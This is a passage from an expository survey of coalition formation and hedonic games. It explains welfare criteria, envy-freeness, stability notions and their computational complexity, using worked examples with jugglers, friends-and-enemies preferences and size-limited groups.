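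An example with strong dislikes shows why the condition is needed. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 value each other at −99, and agents 2 and 3 are neutral. Putting each agent in its own coalition scores 98, close to the best score of 100, because it keeps 1 and 3 apart. But its total satisfaction is 0, while putting 1 and 2 together gives 2.

Random cases are easier still. Bullinger and colleagues consider agents who value each other at 1 if they are compatible and −*n* if they are not. If each pair is compatible with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, a greedy algorithm almost always reaches a constant fraction of the maximum total satisfaction. It builds a group by adding compatible agents until nobody else fits, then starts another, and stops when the groups become too small. With 1,000 agents and a 50% chance that any two are compatible,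 it would stop when a group has fewer than five members. There is almost certainly no group of more than 20 mutually compatible agents, which limits how far the algorithm can fall short of the maximum.

Another of their models concerns teams that may have at most one person in each role, such as designer or project manager. People in different roles may also be incompatible. If there are *k* roles of similar size and the probability of incompatibility is at most proportional to 1/*k*, a greedy algorithm again reaches a constant fraction of the maximum. If this probability stays fixed while the number of roles grows, the approximation factor is proportional to log *n*. Both models assume that incompatibilities arise independently, so the results do not cover workplaces where one unpopular colleague or a feud between two departments produces many incompatibilities at once.

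### An agent who loses so that others gain

A matching with the highest total satisfaction need not be individually rational, and the more agents gain at one agent's expense, the more that agent can lose. Suppose four guests each value Ines's company at 3, while she values each of theirs at −2 and the four are neutral about each other. Each guest who joins her adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the total, so the total is highest, at 4, when all five are together. The four guests then have a utility of 3 each and Ines has −8. A fifth such guest would raise the maximum total to 5 and lower Ines's utility to −10.

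The total does not reflect this, because it depends only on the sum for each pair. It would be the same if Ines and each guest valued each other at 0.5, and then nobody would have reason to complain. A clearing house could instead accept only individually rational matchings. Ines would then be alone, and the total would be 0.

The objection is weaker if the members of a group can share its value. Rahwan and colleagues treat dividing the proceeds as a separate step after choosing the coalitions. If satisfaction were money, each guest could pay Ines 2.50, which would leave her with 2 and each guest with 0.50. Companies that share delivery costs can make payments like these, but hedonic games exclude such payments, and guests at a workshop would probably find them odd.

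Because the sum needs comparable utilities, an agent's choice of units can change the result. Suppose juggler 4 multiplies all of its numbers by ten, giving 50 for clubs, 10 for balls and −20 for the company of juggler 3. Its ranking of the possible outcomes stays the same. Matching A now has a total of 17, and exchanging jugglers 3 and 4 in it gives 26. But the new maximum, 58, gives juggler 4 the clubs alone, moves the friends to the balls and leaves juggler 3 inactive. Juggler 4 goes from having nothing to having its favourite outcome, so agents have a reason to exaggerate their utilities. Pagano and Schlenga point out that Nash welfare avoids this dependence on units, because multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten for every matching.

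When the values are costs in euros, everyone at least uses the same unit. For friendship or enjoyment, an organiser can ask all agents to use one scale, such as Morge and Nongaillard's range from −1 to 1, which limits how far one agent can outweigh the others. But two people who enjoy a hike equally may still rate it 0.4 and 0.9, and the clearing house will favour the one who gives higher ratings.

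## Favouring the worst-off agent, or the product of satisfactions

An organiser who maximises total satisfaction will give the four jugglers matching A, which leaves agent 4 inactive, rather than matching C, in which agents 3 and 4 have the clubs and the friends have the balls. Moving from A to C costs each friend 4, while agent 3 gains 2 and agent 4 gains 3, so the total falls from 17 to 14. An organiser might accept this loss because the purpose of the event is to include everyone, or because agent 4 may not come back after an afternoon of watching. (Researchers on kidney exchange have measured a loss of this kind in transplants.)

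Writers on matching often link this choice to Jeremy Bentham, who judged arrangements by the sum of the happiness they produce, and John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Morge and Nongaillard mention both when they introduce total and minimum satisfaction. The link to Rawls is loose, because his principle concerned the basic institutions of a society and goods such as income and opportunity, not how much people enjoy an outing.

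C has the highest minimum satisfaction of the 63 sound matchings. If any juggler is inactive, the minimum is at most 0. If all four have places, the alternatives to C are B, with a minimum of −1, and the four matchings that separate both the friends and the pair who dislike each other, each with a minimum of 1.

The minimum is a crude measure, however. It ranks A equal to leaving everyone inactive, because the worst-off agent has 0 in both, and it ranks a matching with utilities 3, 3, 3, 3 above one with 2.9, 10, 10, 10. A common way to break ties is to compare the second-worst-off agents, then the third, and so on. This would put A above leaving everyone inactive but would not change the second ranking.

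### Friends and enemies

Maximising the worst-off agent's satisfaction is easier to study when preferences are simple. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2025) considers agents who each sort all the others into friends and enemies. Friendship need not be mutual. Under *friends-first* preferences, an agent wants as many friends in its group as possible and, to break ties, as few enemies as possible. *Enemies-first* preferences reverse these priorities.

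Friends-first and enemies-first preferences are both additively separable, and a friend is worth 1 under both. With *n* agents, an enemy is worth −1/*n* under friends-first preferences, so all of an agent's enemies together subtract less than one friend adds. Under enemies-first preferences, an enemy is worth −*n*, so a single enemy outweighs any number of friends.

Suppose Omar likes Pia, Pia and Quinn like each other, and everyone else is an enemy. If all three form one group, each person has one friend and one enemy. Under friends-first preferences, each then has a utility of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. This is the highest possible minimum utility, since any other matching leaves someone without a friend. Under enemies-first preferences, each person in the group of three would have a utility of 1 − 3 = −2. The highest possible minimum is then 0, for example with Pia and Quinn together and Omar alone.

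### When enemies come first

Under enemies-first preferences, an agent who shares a group with an enemy has at most *n* − 2 friends there. Its utility is at most (*n* − 2) − *n* = −2, so it would rather be alone. An individually rational matching therefore consists of groups in which everyone likes everyone else. Each member of such a group of *t* agents has utility *t* − 1, so maximising the minimum utility means making the smallest group as large as possible.

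Elkind and colleagues give a fast algorithm that uses only pairs and trios. Any group of two or more mutual friends can be split into pairs, plus one trio if its size is odd. So if some acceptable matching leaves nobody alone, some matching into pairs and trios also leaves nobody alone, and an existing method finds one quickly. Every agent then gets at least 1, and nobody could get more than *n* − 1, so the approximation factor is *n* − 1. If every acceptable matching leaves someone alone, the best minimum is 0, and the clearing house can leave everyone alone.

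This guarantee is weak. Given six mutual friends, the algorithm may return three pairs, in which everyone has a satisfaction of 1, when a single group would give everyone 5. But Elkind and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of *n*^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above 0, even if all friendships are mutual. The same limit applies to total satisfaction.

Elkind and colleagues start their proof from the problem of dividing a network of *N* people into as few groups of mutual friends as possible. Earlier work had shown that no fast algorithm can come within a factor of *N*^(1−ε) of the smallest number unless P = NP. They then add *N* newcomers who are friends with one another and with everyone else, for a total of 2*N* agents.

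1. Suppose the original people can form *k* groups. The clearing house can spread the newcomers evenly over these groups. If 12 people form three groups, each group receives four newcomers and has at least five members, so the minimum is at least 4.
2. Now take any matching with a minimum of *s*, where *s* is at least 0. Each group has at least *s* + 1 members, so there are at most 2*N*/(*s* + 1) groups. Removing the newcomers leaves the original people in at most that many groups of mutual friends. With 24 agents and a minimum of 4, there are at most four groups.

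A high minimum satisfaction therefore requires few groups, and is possible when there are few. An algorithm that came close to the highest minimum would also come close to the smallest number of groups.

The problem is easy if no three people are all friends with one another. Groups then have at most two members, and the clearing house only has to check whether it can pair everyone up.

### When friends come first

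Friends-first preferences are easier to satisfy. Let *f* be the smallest number of friends that any agent has. An agent with *f* friends cannot have a utility above *f*. If everyone is in one group, all agents are with all their friends, and enemies lower each agent's utility by less than 1. The highest possible minimum utility is therefore above *f* − 1 and at most *f*, and to reach it, every agent with only *f* friends must be grouped with all of its friends.

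Finding the highest minimum exactly is still NP-hard, even if all friendships are mutual. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of dividing a network into trios of mutual friends and builds a friends-first game from it. Each person in the network becomes four agents: copies of type 1, 2 and 3, and a hub whose only friends are those three copies. Two copies of the same type are friends if the people they stand for are friends. A trio becomes a group of 12, in which everyone has three friends and eight enemies, and so a utility of 3 − 8/*n*. Every agent can reach this utility only if the network divides into trios, because each hub needs its three copies, each copy needs two friends besides its hub, and adding a fourth person's agents to the group would bring too many enemies.

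A simple algorithm puts two agents in the same group whenever a chain of friendships connects them, regardless of the direction of each friendship. Each agent is then grouped with all its friends, but perhaps also with many enemies. If everyone has at least two friends, the approximation factor is 2 − 6/(*n* + 3). If some agent has only one friend, the factor is *n*/2. With 100 agents, these factors are about 1.94 and 50.

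The difference comes from how much enemies can reduce an agent's satisfaction. In a group of 100, an agent with two friends has at most 97 enemies, who reduce its satisfaction from a possible 2 to 1.03. An agent with one friend may have 98 enemies, who reduce its satisfaction from a possible 1 to 0.02. This can happen even when a much better matching is available. Suppose 100 people sit in a circle, each likes the person on the left, and those in even seats also like the person on the right. Friendships connect the whole circle, so the algorithm puts everyone in one group, where the people in odd seats get 0.02. Dividing the circle into 50 pairs of mutual friends would give everyone 1.

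An agent who considers nobody a friend can never have a utility above 0, so the highest possible minimum is 0, and leaving everyone alone achieves it. One such agent can therefore make the measure useless for choosing how to match all the others.

Elkind and colleagues tried a method that puts each agent who has one friend with that friend and otherwise keeps groups as small as possible. These agents get at least the highest minimum, but some of the others may end up alone with 0. A lottery between the two methods, with suitable odds, gives every agent an expected utility within a factor of 2 − 5/(*n* + 3) of the highest minimum. The lottery is fair only before the draw. In their example with 100 agents, every agent's expected utility is at least 0.51, but after the draw either two agents have 0.02 each or 98 agents have 0.

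If all friendships are mutual, the lottery is unnecessary. The algorithm for this case forms a group with more than *n*/2 + 1 members only when everyone in it gets at least the highest achievable minimum utility. In smaller groups, everyone has at least one friend and at most *n*/2 − 1 enemies, so their utility is above 1/2. The approximation factor is 2 − 4/(*n* + 2). When friendships may be one-sided, it is not known whether any fast algorithm without a lottery can guarantee a constant factor.

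### Multiplying the utilities

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the utilities, depends on every agent's utility and, for a given total, is higher when the utilities are more balanced. C is also the best matching for the jugglers by this measure, with about 3.46. The four matchings that split up both pairs have about 2.24, and every individually rational matching with an inactive juggler has 0.

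Nash welfare also removes one reason to misstate preferences. Maximising total satisfaction favours agents who report large numbers, as when juggler 4 multiplied its numbers by ten, and maximising the minimum favours agents who report small ones. If juggler 4 divides its numbers by ten, C appears to give it only 0.3. The highest minimum is then 0.5, in a matching that puts juggler 4 at the clubs with agent 1 or 2, and juggler 4's true utility rises from 3 to 5. Under Nash welfare, C remains the best, because rescaling all of an agent's numbers does not change the ranking of matchings. Pagano and Schlenga point out that this works because being alone always gives 0, so agents can choose their unit but cannot move the zero. An agent could still change the ranking by altering only some of its values.

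The drawback is that one agent with nothing brings the whole product to 0. Pagano and Schlenga see this as an advantage in forming groups, because it favours matchings in which nobody is alone. But if a fifth juggler joined the four, there would still be only four places, so someone would always be inactive and every individually rational matching would have a Nash welfare of 0. Researchers who study the division of goods deal with this by first maximising the number of people who get something, then the product of those people's utilities. Pagano and Schlenga suggest leaving out agents who like nobody, but they do not analyse the idea, and it would not help with a fifth juggler who likes both activities.

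A less equal grouping can have higher Nash welfare. Suppose eight people with enemies-first preferences form two groups of four mutual friends, and Uma, in one group, is also friends with everyone in the other. If she changes groups, satisfaction rises from 3 to 4 for her and the four people she joins, and falls to 2 for the three she leaves. The minimum falls to 2, but the total rises from 24 to 26 and Nash welfare from 3 to about 3.08. Pagano and Schlenga prove that under enemies-first preferences, a move that the mover wants and the new group accepts never lowers Nash welfare, as long as it leaves no one alone.

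Their approximation algorithm for enemies-first preferences uses the same pairs and trios as the one for the minimum. If these can include every agent, every utility is at least 1, so the geometric mean is at least 1, and it cannot exceed *n* − 1. Otherwise every acceptable matching leaves someone alone and has a Nash welfare of 0. The factor is again *n* − 1, but nobody knows whether a fast algorithm could do much better for Nash welfare. They prove only that approximating it within a factor smaller than 1.0000759 is NP-hard in general additively separable games. For friends-first preferences with mutual friendships, they start from pairs and trios, add the remaining agents to these groups, and reach a factor of 2*n*.

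### From groups of two to groups of three

If groups may have at most two members, a clearing house can maximise Nash welfare quickly. Each pair contributes a factor equal to the product of the two values its members give each other. Logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum, so the clearing house can weight each pair by the logarithm of its factor and find the maximum-weight matching that includes everyone.

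For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 value each other at 6, agents 3 and 4 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 value each other at 3, and so do agents 2 and 4. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives a total of 14 and a product of 36. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives a lower total, 12, but a higher product, 81, so maximising Nash welfare selects it.

When groups are limited to three agents, the problem becomes NP-hard, for the same reason as maximising total satisfaction. If friends value each other at 1 and other pairs at less, Nash welfare reaches 2 only when everyone is in a trio of mutual friends. Pagano and Schlenga extend this hardness result to every fixed limit above three. Under enemies-first preferences, pairs and trios still give an approximation factor of one less than the limit, or 2 when the limit is three.

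The change is sharper if the limit applies to the number of groups. With two groups and enemies-first preferences, placing one person determines where their enemies go, then where those people's enemies go, and so on, which leaves few choices. With three groups, it is NP-hard to decide whether a positive Nash welfare is possible, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP.

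### Leaving with the group's consent

Pagano and Schlenga prove that in a symmetric game, where any two agents value each other equally, every matching with positive Nash welfare is *contractually Nash stable*. This means that no agent can gain by moving without making someone in the group it leaves worse off. The result therefore covers every matching whose Nash welfare is within a finite factor of a positive optimum.

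If the optimum is positive, a matching within a finite factor of it also has a positive Nash welfare, so every agent in it has a utility above 0. Suppose an agent wants to leave and nobody in its group would be worse off. Then nobody there gives the agent a positive value, and by symmetry the agent gives none of them a positive value. Its utility is therefore at most 0, a contradiction. The argument needs only positive utilities, so it also covers any matching with a positive minimum, including those that the algorithm with pairs and trios returns. Without symmetry it fails, because an agent may give a positive value to people who give it a negative one.

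Even in a matching with the highest Nash welfare, an agent may want to leave his coalition if he doesn't need its consent. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are all friends, Dan's only friend is Ben, and all four have enemies-first preferences. Nash welfare is highest when Ana is with Carla and Ben is with Dan, which gives everyone a satisfaction of 1. Ben would rather join Ana and Carla, who would welcome him. The three would then get 2 each, but Dan would be alone with 0, so Nash welfare would fall to 0. Dan could block the move only if Ben needed his consent to leave, as contractual stability requires.

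### Envy

Fairness can also mean that no agent would rather be in another's place. Barrot and Yokoo (2019), in *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games*, note that this criterion, unlike the minimum utility, doesn't require comparing one agent's utility with another's. An agent *envies* a member of another group if it would prefer to take that member's place in the group. The envy is *justified* if all the other members of that group would also prefer the exchange, and *weakly justified* if none of them would be worse off.

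In one example, agents 1, 2 and 3 form a group and value one another at 2, and agent 4 is alone. Agents 4 and 1 value each other at −7. Agent 4 and each of agents 2 and 3 value each other at *x*. If *x* is positive, agent 4 envies agent 1, because taking agent 1's place would give it a satisfaction of 2*x*. With *x* = 1, agents 2 and 3 prefer agent 1 to agent 4, so the envy isn't justified. With *x* = 2 they are indifferent, so the envy is weakly justified. With *x* = 3 they prefer agent 4, so it is justified.

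Envy can be applied to the jugglers by counting the activity as part of the place.

| Matching | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare | Cases of envy | Justified cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 14 | −1 | undefined | 4 | 0 |
| C | 14 | 3 | about 3.46 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 at clubs, 2 and 4 at balls | 12 | 1 | about 2.24 | 4 | 1 |
| Everyone inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

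C is the best matching by minimum satisfaction and by Nash welfare, but it has the most justified envy. Each friend would like to replace agent 3 or 4 at the clubs, and the friend who stayed would be happy to lose a partner it dislikes. B has no justified envy, because the friends at the clubs want no one else there, even though agents 3 and 4 would rather do nothing than share the balls. The one case of justified envy in A is agent 4's envy of agent 3, which counts as justified only because agent 3 has the balls alone and nobody else is there to object. Of all 63 matchings, only the one that leaves everyone inactive is free of envy.

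The same thing happens in hedonic games without activities. Leaving each agent alone in its own group is always envy-free, and so is putting all agents in one group, since there is then no other group to envy. Researchers have therefore combined envy-freeness with other requirements.

Core stability already rules out justified envy, because the envious agent and the companions who would welcome it form a blocking coalition. However, core-stable matchings may not exist. Barrot and Yokoo therefore considered matchings that are free of justified envy and meet a weaker requirement, *individual stability*, under which no agent can gain by moving to a group whose members would not mind, or by going alone. Even in symmetric additively separable games, such a matching may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

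Their smallest example has six agents, *a* to *f*. The pair values are 7 for *a* and *b*, 6 for *b* and *c*, 4 for *b* and *d*, 1 for *c* and *d*, 5 for *c* and *e*, 3 for *d* and *e*, 3 for *d* and *f*, and 1 for *e* and *f*. Every other pair has value −9. If *a* and *b* are together, *c*, *d* and *e* must be together for stability. Agent *b* then envies *e*, because *b* would get 10 in *e*'s place, and both *c* and *d* prefer *b* to *e*. If *a* is alone, *b* would leave to join *a* unless it was with both *c* and *d*, so *b*, *c* and *d* must be together, leaving *e* and *f* as a pair. But then *d* can raise its utility from 5 to 6 by joining *e* and *f*, who both like *d*.

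Stronger guarantees are possible when preferences are simpler. For a class that includes friends-first preferences, Barrot and Yokoo give an algorithm that always finds a Pareto-optimal, individually stable and envy-free matching. For a class that includes enemies-first preferences, there is always a Pareto-optimal matching without justified envy.

Fixing the size of the groups also rules out the trivial solutions. Suppose three pairs of friends have to sit at two tables of three. One pair must split up, and each of its members envies the two people sitting with the other, so no seating is envy-free. But this envy is not justified, because the two people each of them envies are friends and want to stay together.

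In *Envy-freeness in 3D hedonic games*, McKay, Cseh and Manlove (2022) worked out how hard it is to avoid envy when every group has three members.

| Envy to avoid | Values | Always possible? | Finding a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, or weakly justified | Symmetric, 0 or 1, at most two friends each | No | Fast |
| Any, or weakly justified | Symmetric, 0 or 1, at most three friends each | No | NP-hard |
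| Justified | 0 or 1 | Yes | Fast |
| Justified | 0, 1 or 2 | No | NP-hard |
| Justified | Symmetric, any whole numbers | No | NP-hard |

When values are symmetric and either 1 (friends) or 0, a clearing house can remove justified envy by repeatedly swapping the envious agent with the envied one. The envied agent has no friends among its two companions, whereas the envious agent is friends with both and has at most one friend in its own group. Each swap therefore raises the number of friendships within groups by at least one, so the process must end. McKay and colleagues use a similar argument when friendship may be one-sided. For symmetric values of any size, they needed a computer search to find a case in which justified envy is unavoidable.

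Earlier work allows limited envy in groups of nearly equal size. If the network of friendships is a tree, a fast algorithm always finds a matching in which no agent would gain more than 1 by taking another agent's place.

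## Which stable outcomes exist and how hard they are to find

A matching with high total or minimum satisfaction, or with no justified envy, can still break up if some agents prefer another coalition. Whether they can switch depends on who may move, a single agent or a group, and on who can block the move. Game theorists have defined a separate kind of stability for each combination.

### Who may move and who can refuse

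Every kind of stability in the table considers only moves that benefit whoever moves. An agent *consents* to another agent's move if the move does not make the consenting agent worse off. The last two columns cover additively separable games without limits on group size.

| Stability | Who moves | Who must consent | Does a stable matching always exist? | Finding out whether one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
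| Nash | one agent | nobody | no | NP-hard |
| Individual | one agent | the group it joins | no | NP-hard |
| Contractual Nash | one agent | the group it leaves | no | NP-hard |
| Contractual individual | one agent | both groups | yes | a fast algorithm finds one |
| Core | a group | nobody outside the group | no | NP-hard, and probably harder |

Requiring consent rules out some moves, which makes it easier for a matching to be stable. Every Nash-stable matching is therefore individually stable, and every individually stable matching is contractually individually stable. In their 2017 paper, Morge and Nongaillard state these implications backwards. Every game has a contractually individually stable matching, so if they were right, every game would also have a Nash-stable one.

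A Nash-stable matching may not exist even with two agents. For example, Vera values Wim's company at 1, and he values hers at −1. If they are together, Wim leaves, and if they are apart, Vera joins him. Keeping them apart is individually stable, because Wim can turn Vera away. Keeping them together is contractually Nash stable, because Vera can refuse to let him go. Neither kind of stability therefore implies the other.

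A contractually individually stable matching always exists. Each move that both groups accept makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so total satisfaction rises with each move and no matching can occur twice. Since there are only finitely many matchings, the moves must end. Every Pareto-optimal matching is also contractually individually stable, because no such move is possible from it.

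### Can a group take an activity that others are using?

In a hedonic game, a group needs only its own members to break away, but when coalitions form around activities, it also needs an activity to move to. Morge and Nongaillard count a group as blocking if it fits the activity's capacity and all its members prefer the new arrangement, which allows the group to expel agents already assigned to that activity.

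Under this definition, no matching of the four jugglers is core stable. If agents 1 and 2 don't have the clubs together, each of them gets less than 8, so they claim the clubs. If they do, agents 3 and 4 get at most 1 each but would get 3 each with the clubs, so they claim them. Morge and Nongaillard's own example has no core-stable matching either, because agents 1 and 2 again like sharing the clubs best, and agent 3 would rather have the clubs alone than anything available when those two have them.

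Suppose instead that a group may use an activity only if it includes everyone who is there now. Newcomers can then take free places if the current participants also gain, but they cannot expel anyone. Matchings A and C are both core stable under this rule. In A, 1 and 2 already fill the clubs, and any group at the balls would have to include 3, who does not want 4 there. In C, both activities are full and nobody wants to be inactive.

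The table also includes the private scramble and the matching with a total of 13 that the selective rule can reach under one way of breaking ties. A single agent may move to a free place or become inactive.

| Matching | Utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nash | Individual | Contractual individual | Core, expelling allowed | Core, no expelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
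| B | 8, 8, −1, −1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| C | 4, 4, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Scramble: 1 and 3 at clubs, 2 and 4 at balls | 5, 1, 5, 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 alone at clubs, 1 and 2 at balls, 4 inactive | 4, 4, 5, 0 | no | no | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, agent 1 would prefer the free place at the clubs and agent 3 would not mind, so the matching is not individually stable. It is still core stable if nobody can be expelled, because agent 3 would gain nothing from agent 1's company, so the two are not a blocking coalition. The *strict core* rules out such cases by counting a group as blocking if at least one member gains and none loses.

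The choice between the two definitions depends on who controls the places. In college admissions, an applicant can displace another only if the college prefers the newcomer. Clubs and balls have no preferences, so the organiser has to decide whether a place belongs to whoever holds it. If it does, even the private scramble is stable, but otherwise the jugglers have no stable outcome.

### Selfish moves when feelings are mutual

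A Nash-stable matching always exists in a symmetric additively separable game, where any two agents value each other equally. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) credits the key observation to Bogomolnaia and Jackson. Suppose an agent leaves companions whom it values at *x* in total for companions whom it values at *y*. Its gain is *y* − *x*, which must be positive. By symmetry, the companions it leaves lose *x* between them, and those it joins gain *y*. Total satisfaction therefore changes by

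(*y* − *x*) − *x* + *y* = 2(*y* − *x*),

which is twice the mover's gain. Since every selfish move raises the total, the agents can never return to an earlier matching, and they must eventually reach one that nobody wants to leave. A matching with the highest total is Nash stable from the start.

With activities, a move that benefits the mover can lower the total. In the last row of the table, agent 1 gains 1 by moving to the clubs, but agent 2 loses 3, so the total falls from 13 to 11. This happens because the total counts each friendship twice, once for each friend, but counts an agent's interest in an activity only once. Adding all the agents' interests to half of what they get from company counts each friendship once, and this sum rises by exactly the mover's gain. In the example it goes from 7 + 3 = 10 to 11 + 0 = 11. A Nash-stable matching therefore exists for any group of jugglers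 whose likes and dislikes are mutual, whatever their interests.

### Why selfish moves may take very long

The argument shows that the moves end, but not that they end soon. If 20 agents have whole-number values between −10 and 10 and all start alone, the total starts at 0 and cannot exceed 3,800. Each move raises it by at least 2, so there are at most 1,900 moves. If the values can be as large as 10³⁰, the limit becomes about 10³² moves.

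*Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) showed that finding a Nash-stable matching in a symmetric game is *PLS-complete*. PLS, or *polynomial local search*, is the class of problems in which a program can quickly check whether a small change would improve a solution, and the aim is to find a solution that no small change improves. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the entire class. A fast method for finding Nash-stable matchings is therefore unlikely to exist, even one that does not imitate selfish moves.

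The proof starts from a game in which each player joins one of two parties and wants to be with people they like. Finding a stable outcome of that game was already known to be PLS-complete. A hedonic game allows any number of groups, so the proof has to force exactly two. One way is to add two agents whom everybody else likes very much but who cannot stand each other. Every other agent then joins one of the two, which is equivalent to choosing a party.

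PLS-complete problems are probably not NP-hard, because if they were, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Finding a Nash-stable matching in a symmetric game is therefore probably easier than finding a matching with the highest total satisfaction. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* shows that finding a Nash-stable matching remains PLS-complete even if every group of two or more must include one particular agent, so that each of the others decides only whether to be in that agent's group.

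Finding an individually stable matching is also PLS-complete in symmetric games, but finding a contractually individually stable one is fast. When an agent moves with the consent of both groups, symmetry implies that it had no friends in the group it left and has no enemies in the group it joins. If it has a friend there, neither of the two can ever leave, because the other would object. If it has no friend there, it gets exactly 0 and can block anyone it dislikes from joining later, so its next move must be to a group with a friend. Each agent therefore moves at most twice.

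This changes when feelings are not mutual. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, studied additively separable games in which every agent starts alone and moves only with the consent of both the group it leaves and the group it joins. The agents can always reach a stable matching in a number of moves that grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But Zech and Bullinger do not know how to find such a sequence of moves quickly, and agents who make whatever move comes up may need exponentially many.

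For other kinds of stability, the moves may never end. Zech and Bullinger proved that it is then computationally hard to tell whether a sequence of moves can reach a stable matching, and whether every sequence must reach one. Their proof works for almost any reasonable kind of single-agent stability, as long as at least one game has no stable matching of that kind. Vera and Wim's game has no Nash-stable matching, so the proof covers Nash stability.

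### The core

The cycle of three agents who each prefer a different partner has no core-stable matching when only pairs may form. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) gives a five-player example with no core-stable outcome even when coalitions can be any size. The players sit at a round table, and each values the player on the left at 2, the player on the right at 1 and the other two at −4. Any group of three or more contains someone who would rather be alone, so a stable outcome could contain only pairs and single players. With five players, someone is always alone. The person to the right of a lone player values that player more than any other partner, and the lone player would rather be in that pair than alone, so the two of them block the outcome.

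Even checking whether one matching is core stable is hard, since 20 agents can form more than a million groups that might block it. Deciding whether a core-stable matching exists involves a second search, for a matching that none of these groups blocks. Woeginger proved that for additively separable games this existence problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of the form "is there an *x* such that every *y* passes a test?" Such complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, so even a computer that could answer any NP question instantly would probably be too slow to solve them.

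Restricting preferences helps, but how it helps depends on the restriction. Woeginger recounts two results by Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung about agents who sort each other into friends and enemies. Under friends-first preferences, a core-stable matching always exists and is easy to find. The clearing house puts two agents in the same group if a chain of friendships leads from each to the other. Suppose some agents want to break away together. Among the groups they come from, there is a group *G* whose members have no friends in the others. If only part of *G* joins the breakaway, at least one of those who join loses a friend and gains none. If all of *G* joins, its members keep the same friends and can gain only enemies. Either way, at least one agent in the breakaway is no better off.

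Stability can conflict with the aim of helping the worst-off. With friends-first preferences, the worst-off of Omar, Pia and Quinn gets at most 2/3, which happens when all three are in one group. But Pia and Quinn are friends and would get 1 each if they left Omar behind, so they block that grouping.

Under enemies-first preferences, a core-stable matching also always exists, and the top-coalition method finds one if it always forms the largest remaining group of mutual friends. But finding the largest group of mutual friends is NP-hard. Every core-stable matching must include a group of that size, because the members of a largest group would otherwise block the matching, so finding a core-stable matching is also NP-hard.

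In *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, Peters and Elkind (2015) identify features of preferences that make it hard to decide whether a stable outcome exists. For core stability, the problem is NP-hard if agents can rank possible partners in any order and can be sufficiently averse to enemies, even if nobody has more than three friends. Sufficiently averse agents like being alone at least as much as being in a group with enemies and no friends. They also prefer a pair with any friend to a larger group with one friend and at least one enemy, or with two friends and at least two enemies. Similar conditions, with a stronger aversion to enemies, make the problem NP-hard for Nash and individual stability.

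These conditions are mild, and they hold in many models besides additively separable games, including *fractional* hedonic games, where an agent's utility is the average of its values for the group's members instead of the sum. A clearing house is therefore unlikely to avoid the difficulty by asking for preferences in a different format, unless that format leaves out much of what agents feel about one another. The proof for the core builds on a nine-agent cycle like Woeginger's round table.

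### When groups have a size limit

Size limits leave fewer groups that can block an outcome. *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (Levinger, Hazon and colleagues, 2024) considers travellers who share vehicles, like one another equally or not at all, and never dislike anyone. If each vehicle holds up to three people and every friendship counts as 1, a core-stable matching always exists.

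The algorithm starts with everyone alone and lets blocking groups form one at a time. Each new group either raises total satisfaction by at least 2 or consists of three mutual friends. Three mutual friends can do no better, so the algorithm sets them aside permanently. Each kind of step can happen only a limited number of times, and the algorithm is fast.

Nobody knows whether the same holds for larger vehicles. Levinger and colleagues tested a limit of five on more than 100 million random networks of 30 people, using a search that lets randomly chosen blocking groups form. The search always found a core-stable matching and had to start again in only 33 cases. This suggests that counterexamples are rare or don't exist, but random networks seldom contain the intricate cycles that such counterexamples usually need.

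If friendships differ in strength, the core can be empty even with a limit of three. Levinger and colleagues give an example with nine people, which a computer checked against every possible matching. With such friendships, deciding whether a core-stable matching exists is NP-hard for any limit of three or more. The strict core can be empty even when all friendships count as 1. If four mutual friends have vehicles that seat three, someone is always in a group of fewer than three, and that person gains by teaming up with two of the others, who lose nothing.

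*Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, by Bullinger and colleagues, studies moves by single agents when groups have lower as well as upper size limits. A lower limit raises the question of whether an agent may leave a group that would then be too small. If it may not, every symmetric game that can meet the limits still has a Nash-stable matching, by the argument about rising totals. If it may, even contractual individual stability can be impossible. Suppose that groups must have two or three members and that Kim has three friends who are neutral about each other. The four have to form two pairs. Someone in the pair without Kim will then join Kim's pair, and nobody objects, not even the partner left alone, who was neutral about the mover.

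If there is only an upper limit, it makes no difference whether agents may leave small groups.

| Stability | Upper limit of 2 | Upper limit of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Individual | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Contractual Nash | fast | NP-hard |
| Contractual individual | fast | fast |

One-sided friendship can rule out individual stability when group size is limited. In one example, agent 1 likes only 2, agent 2 likes only 3, agent 3 likes only 1, and nobody dislikes anyone. If groups can have at most two members, 2 leaves 1 to join 3, then 3 leaves 2 to join 1, and so on, because nobody ever refuses a newcomer. Each pairing is still core stable, because the agent who is joined never gains. Without the size limit, all three could stay together.

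A simple algorithm finds a contractually Nash stable outcome when agents form pairs. The clearing house goes through the agents in any order and gives each one who is still free its favourite free partner, if it likes anyone who is left. The outcome is stable because agents who chose got the best partner available, and the agents they chose cannot leave without their consent. In the cycle of three agents who each prefer a different partner, the algorithm pairs agents 1 and 2. Agent 2 would rather be with 3, but agent 1 does not consent.

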